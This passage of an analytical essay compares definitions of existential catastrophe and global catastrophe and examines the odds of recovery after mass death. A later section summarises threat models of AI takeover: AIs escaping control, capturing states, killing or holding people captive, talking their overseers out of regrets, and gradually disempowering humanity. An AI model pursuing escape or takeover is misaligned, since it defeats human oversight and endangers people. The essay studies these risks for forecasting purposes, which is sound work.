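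The 10% threshold is very high by historical standards. *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the results, notes that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over a few decades. It is unclear whether any event in recorded history killed 10% within the five-year limit. But the threshold is very low for an existential catastrophe, because up to 90% of humanity could survive. Neither of the tournament's outcomes matches Ord's definition, which Hadshar calls strictly broader than the one the tournament used.

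In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley count an event as a global catastrophe only if it kills at least 5 billion people. They wanted to work out how much governments should spend to protect people who are already alive, so they had to connect the chance of a catastrophe with each person's chance of dying. They expect world population to stay under 9 billion until 2035, so if everyone is equally exposed, a person's chance of dying in such a catastrophe before then is at least five in nine.

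Whether a nuclear war would count as a global catastrophe under this threshold depends on disputed climate models. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one team's estimate that over 5 billion people could die after a war between Russia and the United States, mainly because smoke would block sunlight and cause crops to fail. Another team expects less soot and milder effects.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study that brought together people with sharply opposed views on the danger from AI, used a definition closer to Ord's. It defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse is unrecoverable if either the human population or annual world output falls below a threshold before 2100 and stays below it continuously for at least a million years. The thresholds are 1 million people and $1 trillion in 2022 dollars.

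### Four cases

These definitions can classify the same event differently, as some invented cases show. Suppose that without a catastrophe, 8 billion people would be living on Earth at any time for the next million years, and that each year of life is worth the same. The future then contains 8,000 trillion person-years. In every case below, the deaths happen within five years.

- (a) A war kills 99% of people, and numbers return to 8 billion after 500 years.
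- (b) A war kills 99% of people, and the population stays at 80 million for the rest of the million years.
- (c) A war kills 60% of people, and the population stays at 3.2 billion.
- (d) The same thing happens as in (b), but humanity had a chance of settling other planets.

Case (a) is Parfit's 99% war with a recovery added. Even if the population stayed at 80 million for the full 500 years and then returned at once to its earlier level, the loss would be 7.92 billion people times 500 years, or about 4 trillion person-years, which is 0.05% of all future person-years. The population would have to stay at 80 million for about 505,000 years before the loss reached 50%.

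This result depends heavily on the million-year baseline. *High risk, low reward* includes a simple model in which every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and every century survived has the same value, v. The expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. With a risk of 0.1% a century, the future is worth 999 centuries like this one, and case (a) would remove about 0.5% of that value. With a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries. Five centuries at 1% of the normal population would lose about 67% of that value, assuming the survivors faced the same risk.

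On that pessimistic assumption, only the remaining 33% would be lost if the death toll rose from 99% to 100%, and the majority would be right about which gap is larger. Case (a) would still not count as an existential catastrophe under a definition that requires a permanent loss, such as Ord's, because life eventually returns to normal. Parfit's ordering can also hold despite high risk today if the risk soon falls to a very low level and stays there. *High risk, low reward* argues that there isn't good support for expecting this.

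Case (b) removes 99% of future person-years, so it counts as an existential catastrophe whether the loss threshold is 50% or 90%. Case (c) removes 60%, so it counts only at the 50% threshold. Case (c) also involves 4.8 billion deaths, slightly too few to be a *global* catastrophe by Shulman and Thornley's definition, so an event can be existential under one reasonable definition without being a global catastrophe under another.

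Case (b) fails the Forecasting Research Institute's population test, because 80 million people is eighty times the limit. It meets the output test if average output stays below $12,500 per person a year (a trillion dollars divided among 80 million people) for the whole million years. In case (c) the threshold is about $310 a year, less than a dollar a day, so the case counts only if the 3.2 billion people are extremely poor.

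Today's average output per person is slightly above the $12,500 line, since $1 trillion is less than 1% of current world output, according to Matthews (2024) in Vox. The line therefore doesn't separate comfort from misery. If 80 million survivors each produced as much as the average person does now, their total output would be just too high to meet the test for an unrecoverable collapse, but a small drop would bring it under the limit. Matthews sums up the institute's two outcomes as "extinction or, at best, hell on earth", but a small world with roughly today's average income could also count as an unrecoverable collapse.

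Case (d) depends on what the war does to the chance of settling space. Let the million years on Earth be worth 1, and suppose that before the war humanity had a 10% chance of settling other planets, which would add 100. The expected value of the future was then 11. After the war, life on Earth is worth only 0.01, but the survivors' descendants might still expand:

| Chance of settlement after the war | Share of expected value lost | Counts at 50%? | Counts at 90%? |
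|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, as before | 9% | No | No |
| 5% | 54% | Yes | No |
| 1% | 91% | Yes | Yes |
| 0% | 99.9% | Yes | Yes |

If the chance is unchanged, a permanent 99% fall in the Earth's population is not an existential catastrophe, because nearly all the expected value was beyond the Earth. By the same reasoning, case (a) could be an existential catastrophe if the war used up something people needed to leave the Earth, since most of the value could be lost even though the population recovered. Parfit's 1984 argument relied on the Earth remaining habitable, but Parfit (2017) also mentioned what our successors could achieve "elsewhere in our galaxy".

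Putting the definitions side by side shows how little they overlap:

| Definition | (a) 99% die, recovery | (b) 80 million for good | (c) 3.2 billion for good | (d) As (b), with space settlement at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% die within five years | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| At least 5 billion deaths | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left | No | No | No | No |
| Under 1 million people for a million years | No | No | No | No |
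| Output under $1 trillion a year for a million years | No | If under $12,500 a person | If under about $310 a person | As (b), if people never expand |
| More than 50% of expected value lost for good | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on the chance of expansion |
| More than 90% of expected value lost for good | No | Yes | No | Depends on the chance of expansion |

The last two rows are based on the assumption that value is proportional to the number of people. Someone who cares mainly about science, art and justice might disagree about case (b), because 80 million people with a million years ahead of them could perhaps achieve most of what 8 billion could, only more slowly. On that view, even a permanent loss of 99% of the population need not destroy most of the future's value.

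### Whether a much smaller population would recover

People who witness a war like the one in case (a) won't know whether it is case (b), so a definition based on expected value has to use the odds of recovery at the time. If failing to recover means a permanent population of 80 million, the war counts at the 50% threshold only if the chance of failure is at least slightly above 50%, and at the 90% threshold only if that chance is at least about 91%.

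Few people have studied these odds. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* introduces Rodriguez, who had by then joined the organisation, as the person who may have spent the most time on the question. She asked whether the survivors would die out within decades and, if not, whether their descendants would rebuild an industrial civilisation.

Rodriguez examined immediate survival after three levels of damage in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*. She thought extinction was exceedingly unlikely if 50% of people died and infrastructure stayed intact, very unlikely if 90% died in a disaster that also wrecked infrastructure and cooled the climate, and fairly unlikely even if 99.99% died, leaving only 800,000 people. Survivors could live at first on stored food and other supplies, which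 would give them time to learn farming and fishing. Many would already know how to farm, since between 1 and 2 billion people are probably subsistence farmers.

Rodriguez's main argument is that survivors would be scattered, so a drought or an epidemic that wiped out one group would leave others unharmed. She imagines 8 million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000, each with a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about one in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it rises to 45%, but she finds it hard to believe that groups that large would each have a 99% chance of dying out. The calculation depends on the assumption of independence, and she acknowledges that anything that struck all the groups together would make extinction more likely.

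Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. The smallest population with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth is much lower, at 100 to 1,000 people. The tournament's limit of 5,000 falls between these figures, so its "extinction" could include a disaster from which humanity recovers, though she would probably consider recovery less likely than extinction.

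Historical precedents are weak evidence about what would follow a worldwide loss of most people. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimate that epidemics brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, but the rest of the world was still functioning and the colonists kept arriving. He also notes that newer evidence casts doubt on the old idea that the Toba eruption nearly wiped humans out, so it may not be an example of recovery from a few thousand people.

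Population growth alone would not be a serious obstacle. A population would need to grow by about 0.9% a year to go from 80 million to 8 billion in 500 years. Rodriguez mentions that the world's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, which implies growth of 1.3% to 1.7% a year. But that group lived within larger societies that had not collapsed. Survivors of a global war would have to restore the farming and industry needed to feed 8 billion people.

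In a separate draft, written in 2019 and 2020 and posted more than two years later, Rodriguez considered what would happen if survivors went back to hunting and gathering. She expected agriculture to return quickly in a suitable climate, because people in several parts of the world invented it independently after the last ice age. She was more worried about industry, because the industrial revolution happened only once and nobody can tell from history whether it was likely or lucky.

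The survivors would have some advantages over their ancestors, including scrap metal to melt down, machines to copy, and books in perhaps 80,000 libraries in dry countries unlikely to take part in a nuclear war. Easily reached fossil fuels would be scarcer, but one American surface mine produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice as much as all of Great Britain did in 1850. However, small populations tend to lose skills because they have fewer pupils who might surpass their teachers. Even large societies can lose skills, as when people mostly forgot how to build in concrete until 1824, although Roman concrete buildings were still standing.

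Rodriguez guessed that rebuilding would take 100 to 3,700 years in the best case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in a pessimistic one. Both ranges are compatible with the conclusion in case (a). Holding the population at 80 million for 33,000 years would remove about 3% of the million-year future. She put the odds of recovering technological civilisation at between 97% and 99.99%.

Those odds depend on the questionable assumption that people who survive long enough will rebuild. They measure only the chance that no natural disaster wipes people out first, using an annual risk of one in 870,000. That risk figure comes from the survival record of the whole genus *Homo*. The shorter record of *Homo sapiens* alone shows only that the annual risk is likely below one in 87,000 and almost certainly below one in 14,000. At those rates, the chance of lasting 33,000 years would be 68% and 9% respectively.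 Both rates are upper limits, so the true odds may be much better. But the rates cover only natural dangers, and a society that regained industry might also regain the weapons that had destroyed the last one.

When Rodriguez posted the draft, she warned that parts of it were likely to be substantially wrong and said she had come to see permanent stagnation as somewhat more likely. Her main reason was that extreme climate warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years. She also doubted there would be enough natural resources to rebuild after many collapses.

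Preparation could improve the odds of recovery. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), which models how civilisations collapse and recover, treats both the extent of recovery and the delay before it as things people can change. It suggests storing essential knowledge, and cites the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway, which holds over a million seed samples. The model can show how much such measures would help a society that rebuilds, but it is not evidence that survivors would rebuild.

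On the available evidence, a war that killed 99% of people would probably not be an existential catastrophe. This conclusion deserves only modest confidence because it rests largely on one researcher's work. The conclusion is weakest for a disaster that also changes the climate for a very long time.

### Why mass death matters anyway

The 7.92 billion deaths in case (a) would be a major loss even if the case does not count as an existential catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify this spending, because the people at risk include a government's own citizens.

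Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war, into a risk of at least 17% that a catastrophe kills at least 5 billion people. Spread evenly over the century, this gives an average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within a decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. However, they switch definitions in this calculation, because Ord's 10% for AI includes futures in which most people survive, and they count all of it as a risk of at least 5 billion deaths. If half of the AI risk involved no mass death, the total would fall from 17% to about 12%.

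They also think arguments like Parfit's are a poor basis for government policy. Many voters do not believe that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Taking seriously the view that it would be would require people today to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in existential risk.

A participant on the sceptical side of the Forecasting Research Institute's study argued that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should prompt the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. Under the study's definition, such an event would be an existential catastrophe only if civilisation also failed to recover for a million years.

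Whether an event counts as existential matters more in practice for measures that do little to prevent deaths but could help survivors rebuild. Shulman and Thornley give the example of refuges designed to help civilisation recover, which would do little for most people alive today. Governments therefore have little reason to build them if cost-benefit analysis is based on present lives. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund refuges to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for the long-term future, and they encourage people who care about that future to persuade others to pay more.

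## Human survival without control, and replacement by successors

The number of living humans can be a misleading test of whether an existential catastrophe has occurred. In one scenario, nine billion people live comfortably in 2106, but AI systems own almost everything and no human decision can change that. In another, the last *Homo sapiens* has died, but conscious digital minds who remember their human ancestors go on writing novels and doing science. An extinction-based forecast would not count the first scenario as a catastrophe but might count the second. Definitions based on lost value or lost potential can classify both scenarios the opposite way.

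### Who counts as humanity

Bostrom, Ord and Greaves all extend "humanity" beyond the human species, but for different reasons. Bostrom simply doubts that the species boundary matters. Ord cares about moral agency, because humans are the only beings we know of that can examine the world and decide to do what is best, and if they fail, that capacity may vanish. If people ever gave rise to new kinds of moral agents, he would count them as humanity too. Greaves cares about intelligence and the capacity for well-being, so in her view a species or machine with both could replace us without any catastrophe, even if it evolved from a competitor.

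This is why Greaves's definition by extinction refers to "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Suppose AI systems replace people and run a civilisation with factories, laboratories and something like art, but feel nothing. Bostrom has called such a world a "Disneyland with no children". Under Greaves's definition, this outcome is extinction. Bostrom's phrase, "Earth-originating intelligent life", might include these systems, in which case he would have to class the outcome as a loss of desirable development instead. Ord would have to decide whether a being without feelings can respond to moral reasons.

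In a footnote, however, she allows for an exception, in which non-sentient AI takes over, humanity dies out, and the AI then creates large numbers of other beings whose lives go well. Greaves says this need not be an existential catastrophe, because what matters more fundamentally is that many beings live good lives throughout the long future. The extinction wording alone doesn't allow this exception, since for a while no intelligent, sentient life from Earth would exist. A definition based on expected value can allow it, provided the good outcome was likely enough at the time of the takeover. If that outcome had only a 5% chance, and the alternative was a future worth nothing, the takeover would remove about 95% of expected value and would count as an existential catastrophe even at the 90% threshold.

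In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli writes that a useful concept of "us" has to be broad enough to include our descendants and narrow enough to exclude dangerous AI. Who counts as one of us depends partly on what a person is. According to animalism, each of us is a human organism, so no digital mind could be one of us. According to the psychological approach, each of us is a mind. Many people have the intuition that they would go wherever their brain went in a transplant, which seems to support this view. On the psychological approach, a person's mind transferred to a computer could be one of us, and perhaps so could an AI whose mind was similar enough to ours.

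Sauchelli also imagines descendants who have become a new species because of environmental damage, but who speak some of our languages and appreciate most of our culture. It would be odd to call their arrival a catastrophe. Evolution is too slow to produce such a species by 2106, so for an eighty-year estimate the unclear cases are uploads, AI systems and people who have used technology to change themselves drastically.

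### The end of the species as the loss

Some philosophers think it matters whether our successors are human. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On this definition, humanity would end if uploads or AI replaced people, even if the machines could do everything people can. She regards such a replacement as no better than extinction without successors.

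Finneron-Burns begins by arguing that if only abilities and flourishing matter, as the broader view holds, we seem to have no reason to regret being replaced by machines with the same abilities, and may even have a reason to hurry. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* accepts this conclusion and argues that we should engineer our own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to artificial creatures with better lives. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to explain what is important about being human. Finneron-Burns draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who distinguished between what matters from a cosmic point of view and what matters to us. Which species makes art and discoveries may not matter from a cosmic point of view, but we can still care that ours does, because we feel kinship with other humans.

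Finneron-Burns excludes both AI successors and uploaded humans, but kinship is a better argument against the AIs. Few people would feel kinship with an AI that had wiped out their neighbours, but a mother whose daughter became an upload might well still regard her as family.

Her definition also counts humanity as having ended in several cases where people survive. She includes a catastrophe that leaves just one man and one woman, a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason, and a world in which every human life is wretched. She doesn't require the loss to be permanent, so a decade of universal misery would seem to end humanity, and a recovery would bring it back. A forecaster who used her definition would have to add a condition about permanence.

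Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, take a position between Finneron-Burns's and Shiller's. They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them. But they also hold that if climate change or an incurable virus brought humanity close to extinction, a successor might be able to preserve that value and pass it on. Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, considers the view that we should sustain humanity for its own value and not to add more happy lives. In a passage Finneron-Burns quotes, he locates what is special about humanity in capacities such as language, moral sensitivity and art. A successor could share these capacities, so Frick may support her position less than he first appears to.

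The disagreement can greatly change an estimate. Suppose a forecaster sees a 4% chance that everyone dies by 2106 without successors, and a 6% chance that everyone willingly gives way to flourishing digital descendants. The risk is 10% under Finneron-Burns's definition and 4% under Greaves's. Shiller might count the 6% chance of digital descendants as a reason for hope.

### People alive, AI in control

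The Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI risk counted only extinction and unrecoverable collapse. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected in comments on the institute's announcement that most of the AI catastrophes he expects would be neither. AI would make the economy grow enormously, and whoever held power would probably keep some humans around. He gave five examples:

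1. **Violent takeover.** AIs escape human control and kill hundreds of millions or billions of people while seizing power. They later leave the survivors perhaps a billionth or a trillionth of all resources, which is still enough to support a huge digital population.
2. **Capture of a state.** AIs gain control of an AI company, work with a powerful country and gradually come to control it. At first mass killing would offend their human allies, and by the time they no longer need allies, it would serve no purpose.
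3. **Peaceful competition.** AIs negotiate legal rights and earn most of the world's wealth through their work. They respect ordinary property, but not humanity's claim to space.
4. **Captivity.** AIs take over with particular wishes about people, such as wanting to gloat, and force them to do things they never agreed to.
5. **Near-extermination.** AIs kill nearly everyone, leaving fewer than a million people alive, but freeze some others and keep the means to recreate the population. Later they give humanity a moderate share of resources.

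None of the first four is extinction. The fifth might temporarily count as extinction under the earlier tournament's threshold of 5,000 survivors, depending on how many people were still awake and whether the frozen ones counted as alive.

None of them is an unrecoverable collapse by the institute's thresholds either. In the first four scenarios the population stays above 1 million, and in the fifth it could recover long before a million years had passed. The test based on world output fails because it does not distinguish between human and AI production, so output could rise a thousandfold while people owned and produced nothing.

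If an existential catastrophe is defined by lost expected value, whether a takeover counts depends mainly on what the AIs do with the resources they don't give to people. Suppose the expected value of the future was 100 before the takeover, nearly all of it from resources beyond the Earth. If the AIs' projects are worthless, every scenario loses almost all of that value and counts at both the 50% and 90% thresholds. If the AIs are conscious and lead fairly good lives, their future might be worth 30, and the 70% loss would count only at the 50% threshold. If their future were worth 60, the 40% loss would meet neither threshold, unless the scenario also involved a great deal of suffering, as captivity might.

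A person who never expected humanity to leave the Earth could judge the second and third scenarios less harshly. Greenblatt concedes that they look acceptable if the aim is for people now alive to live full lives with reasonable resources. He still calls them existential catastrophes because he measures them against humanity's long-run potential. He also notes that nobody could be confident before such a takeover that its outcome would be this mild.

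Greenblatt estimated that the institute's definition covers only about a quarter of the existential risk he expects from AI takeover, and that extinction is perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI. If both figures refer to the same set of outcomes, about 20% of that risk is extinction, 5% is collapse and 75% is neither. A forecaster who shared his view and gave 5% under the institute's definition would give about 20% under his. But multiplying everyone's forecast by four would be a mistake. Greenblatt noticed that the study's participants who worried most about AI seemed to disagree with him about what a takeover would look like.

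The institute replied that it had wanted something closer to Ord's definition but could not find satisfactory rules for deciding whether an unrecoverable dystopia or the destruction of humanity's potential had occurred. Its advisers from the worried side thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. The narrower definition made the question easier to settle, but if Greenblatt is right, it excluded most of the risk the question was meant to measure.

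The size of this gap depends on whether AIs with complete power would let people live. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt later guessed that a takeover by misaligned AIs would lead to extinction about 25% of the time and would kill about half of all people on average. He argues that rapid industrial expansion would kill everyone by default, perhaps by boiling the oceans. But keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the AIs' eventual resources, so even a very weak motive to spare them might be enough. He thinks there is roughly a 70% chance that the AIs would have such a motive and that it would be strong enough. People could still die in the takeover itself, or because the AIs actively wanted them dead.

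Greenblatt himself says these are speculative guesses. A reader who shared many of his intuitions gave no more than a 10–15% chance that the AIs would care even a little about humans. On that view, most takeovers would end in extinction, and it would matter much less whether a forecast was about extinction or loss of control. If the chance of takeover is 10%, Greenblatt's figure implies a 2.5% chance of extinction from takeover. Someone who thought 90% of takeovers would kill everyone would put it at 9%.

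### Successors people would choose

A forecast that counts every transfer of power to AI as a catastrophe would include some outcomes people might want, such as deferring to AI advisers who represent them faithfully or choosing AI heirs to look after their resources. Greenblatt counts chosen successors as human even if they are not biologically human. He would therefore count AI control as a catastrophe only if the AIs were never meant to be successors, or if they were but are seriously misaligned. One sign of misalignment would be that the group who appointed them later thought it would have been much better to choose better-aligned AIs or keep control.

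Greenblatt's test relies on consent, while Greaves looks for sentience and intelligence and Finneron-Burns requires a human body. In the notes for Redwood Research, he applies the same idea to individuals. He does not count becoming an upload as death if the person agrees to it or would approve of it on reflection, but he does if an AI rewires people's brains so that they approve of it. If AIs forcibly uploaded everyone into happy digital lives that they would have rejected on reflection, Greenblatt would call this extinction. Under Greaves's definition it would not be, as long as the uploads were sentient.

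The weak point of the test is whose approval counts. A dictator could appoint an AI successor that carried out his wishes perfectly and have no regrets, but everyone else would have lost control for good. Greenblatt could still count this as a totalitarian lock-in, which he treats as a separate existential risk from AI. The AIs might also talk the people who appointed them out of any regrets.

### Losing control gradually

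People could also lose control without any AI seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well largely because those systems depend on human participation. Businesses need workers, who then have money to spend. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. As AI takes over these roles, this dependence weakens. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of some states funded by oil revenue. Redistribution could keep people fed but would make them more dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

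Kulveit and colleagues identify the catastrophe as the permanent disempowerment of humanity, which could be relative or absolute. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be as well off as today or better, but almost all economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities in a rich economy because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, which could end in extinction. They argue that even relative disempowerment would be an "enormous loss of human potential", because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends.

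Relative disempowerment would never meet the Forecasting Research Institute's thresholds, and absolute disempowerment would meet them only if the population fell below 1 million and stayed there. Under a definition based on expected value, relative disempowerment raises the same question as Greenblatt's scenarios. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy devoted to vast computations for "human-irrelevant goals". If those computations included minds that enjoyed their lives, somebody who counts all welfare equally would need a further argument to conclude that most of the value had been lost.

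They also quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He places most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. Over eighty years, his probability for this loss of control is therefore almost the same as his probability for the extinction that follows. The two probabilities would be very different for someone who expected people to survive for two centuries after losing control.

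Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another gradual route, the *accumulative* catastrophe, in which smaller harms weaken society until some trigger brings it down. She contrasts this with a *decisive* catastrophe, which is abrupt, as when a superintelligent system pursues a goal that destroys humanity. Her example of an accumulative catastrophe is set in 2040, after years of manipulation, surveillance, job losses and cyberattacks. AI-driven attacks then black out power grids on three continents, markets crash, and distrustful countries fail to cooperate and slide into war.

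In this account the causes accumulate, but the catastrophe itself is an unrecoverable collapse. That could in principle meet the institute's thresholds, whereas relative disempowerment doesn't require any collapse. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have fallen without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. Interconnection is a good reason to think a collapse could spread everywhere, but it doesn't show that the survivors would never rebuild, and Rodriguez's work suggests that they probably would.

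Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the conflict and collective action that might slow or reverse society's slide towards disaster. This is somewhat unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, and argue that companies and states that keep humans in charge will lose out to those that don't. Kasirzadeh's model also allows for temporary recoveries. Still, Jedlička's objection gives forecasters a reason to lower the odds of gradual disempowerment and to hesitate to call it permanent, since people who had lost most of their influence by 2070 might spend the next thirty years fighting to get it back.

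## How to judge permanence before the period ends

In 2106 those people might still be fighting, and nobody would know whether they would win. Eighty years is too short to show that a loss is permanent. The same problem arises with a civilisation that collapsed in 2080 or a tyranny that took power in 2095.

Extinction is the exception. If anyone is still alive in 2106, it hasn't happened, and if everyone has died by then, events in the following centuries are unlikely to change that conclusion. The only unclear cases are strange ones, such as Greenblatt's scenario in which AIs keep the means to recreate the population.

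For every other kind of existential catastrophe, a forecaster has to choose whether to require the loss to last forever, require it to last for a long but fixed time, or count any event that makes recovery sufficiently unlikely.

### Requiring the loss to last

The reference article *Existential catastrophe* requires a collapse to be global and irreversible. Taken literally, this means what people do in the year 50,000 could determine whether a collapse in 2080 qualifies.

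Forecasters can still give a figure under such a rule, but it may never be possible to confirm that the event occurred. A full recovery in 2300 would show that the loss was not permanent, but a tyranny still in power in 3000 could still fall later.

This makes it hard to tell whether anyone is good at such forecasts. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues point out in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that most evidence about forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions with answers due within two years. In one large project, the average question stayed open for 214 days.

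Forecasters also need to ask whether the loss is permanent, not whether the regime is. In the forum post *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, Arepo (2022) quotes Ord's view that dystopias end, "as they eventually must", and that humanity would then be much more likely to fall into extinction or collapse than to fulfil its potential. On this view, a tyranny can do permanent damage even though it will end. The surveillance state that Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine lasts only a few thousand years, until a supervolcano kills everyone. A forecaster who required the regime to last for ever would have to exclude this case.

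### Counting events that leave little hope

Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that Bostrom's definition gives an odd result for a dictatorship with a slight chance of escape, whether or not the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe. If it does not count, the definition excludes an event that we should try to prevent for the same reasons as existential catastrophes. If it does count and humanity later escapes, the supposedly permanent loss was temporary. They attribute the problem to treating humanity's potential as either intact or gone, when such a takeover would destroy most of it but not all.

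Greaves describes a case she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", in which a global dictatorship's structure and technology make it highly likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that somebody overthrows it. She thinks the takeover is an existential catastrophe despite this chance. If the future was worth 100 before the takeover and would be worth nothing if the dictatorship lasted, its expected value is now 1, a loss of 99%. Under a definition based on what actually follows, the takeover is instead *probably* an existential catastrophe, with a probability of about 99%.

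Ord's definition also allows for such cases. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he includes a nearly complete loss of potential where "there remains some remote chance of recovery". He does not say how remote the chance has to be, but a loss threshold α sets a limit. If recovery would restore everything and failure to recover would make the future worthless, the chance of recovery must be below 10% for a 90% threshold and below 50% for a 50% threshold.

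The advantage of this rule is that a verdict given in 2106 can stand whatever happens later. If humanity overthrew the dictatorship in 2300, Greaves would describe the whole story as an existential catastrophe followed by an existential eucatastrophe. Given what people knew at the time, preventing the takeover would still have been worth almost any sacrifice. If the last chance of escape disappeared instead, Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count a second existential catastrophe, because most of the remaining expected value would have gone. In the example above, the first catastrophe removes 99 points and the second removes 1. Both qualify because the threshold applies to the value left just before each event, so very unequal losses could each count as one existential catastrophe. This doesn't affect an estimate of the chance of *at least one* catastrophe within eighty years.

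A harder problem is that the people judging the chance of recovery may lack the crucial evidence. Greaves illustrates this with a case called "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for nearly everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. In fact, powerful AI has made the dictatorship permanent, but only the regime's inner core knows this. An honest panel of outsiders meeting in 2106 might put the chance of recovery at 60% and conclude that no existential catastrophe had occurred.

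Greaves thinks the catastrophe in this case is the takeover, and that a later discovery of the truth would only inform people of it. Her formula gives that result if we revise the probabilities by asking what the discovery would cause, because finding out about the lock-in would not make the regime more durable. If we treat the discovery as evidence instead, expected value drops sharply on the day of the news, and the news counts as the catastrophe. The distinction comes from decision theory, where philosophers disagree about whether to judge an act only by what it causes or also by what it indicates.

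This rule identifies which event was the catastrophe, but the panel still can't see the lock-in. A forecaster who uses the rule therefore has to say whether an event counts because recovery is unlikely or because it looks unlikely to whoever gives the verdict, since the two could differ for centuries under a secretive regime.

### Replacing "for ever" with a million years

The Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI risk instead required a collapse to last continuously for at least a million years. Josh Rosenberg, a co-author, wrote in the comment replying to Greenblatt that even after interviewing several experts, the team had struggled to find satisfactory rules for judging dystopia and especially lost potential.

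Population and economic output can show whether civilisation has collapsed, but both could be high under a tyranny. The institute did ask separately about futures in which people rate their lives below 4 out of 10 on average. That measure would detect a miserable dystopia but miss what Ord calls a "desired dystopia", such as a world that has locked in a single fundamentalist religion and whose people are content. Lost potential is even harder to measure, because it requires comparing the actual world with futures that never happened.

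Rosenberg did not explain in the comment why the team chose a million years, but the figure makes some sense given Rodriguez's work. Her pessimistic range for rebuilding industry ends at 33,000 years, and a society that has not recovered after thirty times that long probably never will.

Requiring a much shorter duration would include many collapses that end in recovery. If survivors never die out and have a 0.1% chance of rebuilding in any given century, the chance that they are still in ruins is 99% after 1,000 years, 37% after 100,000 years, and about one in 22,000 after a million years. A thousand-year rule would therefore count almost all such collapses, and a million-year rule almost none. On average, the survivors would need about 100,000 years to rebuild, which would take up roughly a tenth of a million-year future.

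On some views of the future's value, even a million years is not equivalent to "for ever". Arepo argues that a delay of 10 million years would matter little if humanity then spread through the universe, because nearly all the value lies there. A collapse that lasted two million years and ended in galactic expansion would meet the institute's test, but by Arepo's reckoning almost none of the future's value would be lost.

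Because the rule includes the word "continuously", the original collapse would no longer qualify if output rose above the institute's limit for a single century in the year 400,000 and then fell again for good. But the survivors don't have to live through the whole million years. If they died out after 20,000 years, the population would remain below the limit from then on, so the rule, read literally, also covers a slow extinction that begins with a collapse this century.

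The million-year clause makes the question more precise, but people in 2100 still could not answer it. Rosenberg and colleagues planned to have panels of researchers decide whether AI had caused a catastrophe and settle unclear cases about people who became digital. They did not ask a panel to decide whether a collapse would last. Participants had to judge that themselves when making their forecasts, as they would have if the rule had said "for ever".

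One could ask a panel in 2100 to estimate the chance that a collapse would last a million years, and count the collapse as an existential catastrophe if the estimate was above 90%. Forecasters could then learn the result within the period, but they would be predicting the panel's opinion. The panel might also be hard to assemble after a collapse, and hard to trust under a dictatorship.

### One set of beliefs, several estimates

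An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. A forecaster thinks at most one of three events will happen by 2106: a tyranny with advanced surveillance, a collapse made worse by extreme warming, or a nuclear war. In each case humanity either recovers fully, or never recovers and loses everything.

| Event | Chance by 2106 | Chance of full recovery | Chance that it happens and humanity never recovers | Removes over 90% of expected value? | Removes over 50%? |
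|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyranny | 2% | 5% | 1.9% | Yes | Yes |
| Collapse with warming | 5% | 30% | 3.5% | No | Yes |
| Nuclear war | 10% | 80% | 2.0% | No | No |
| **Existential risk** | | | **7.4%** | **2%** | **7%** |

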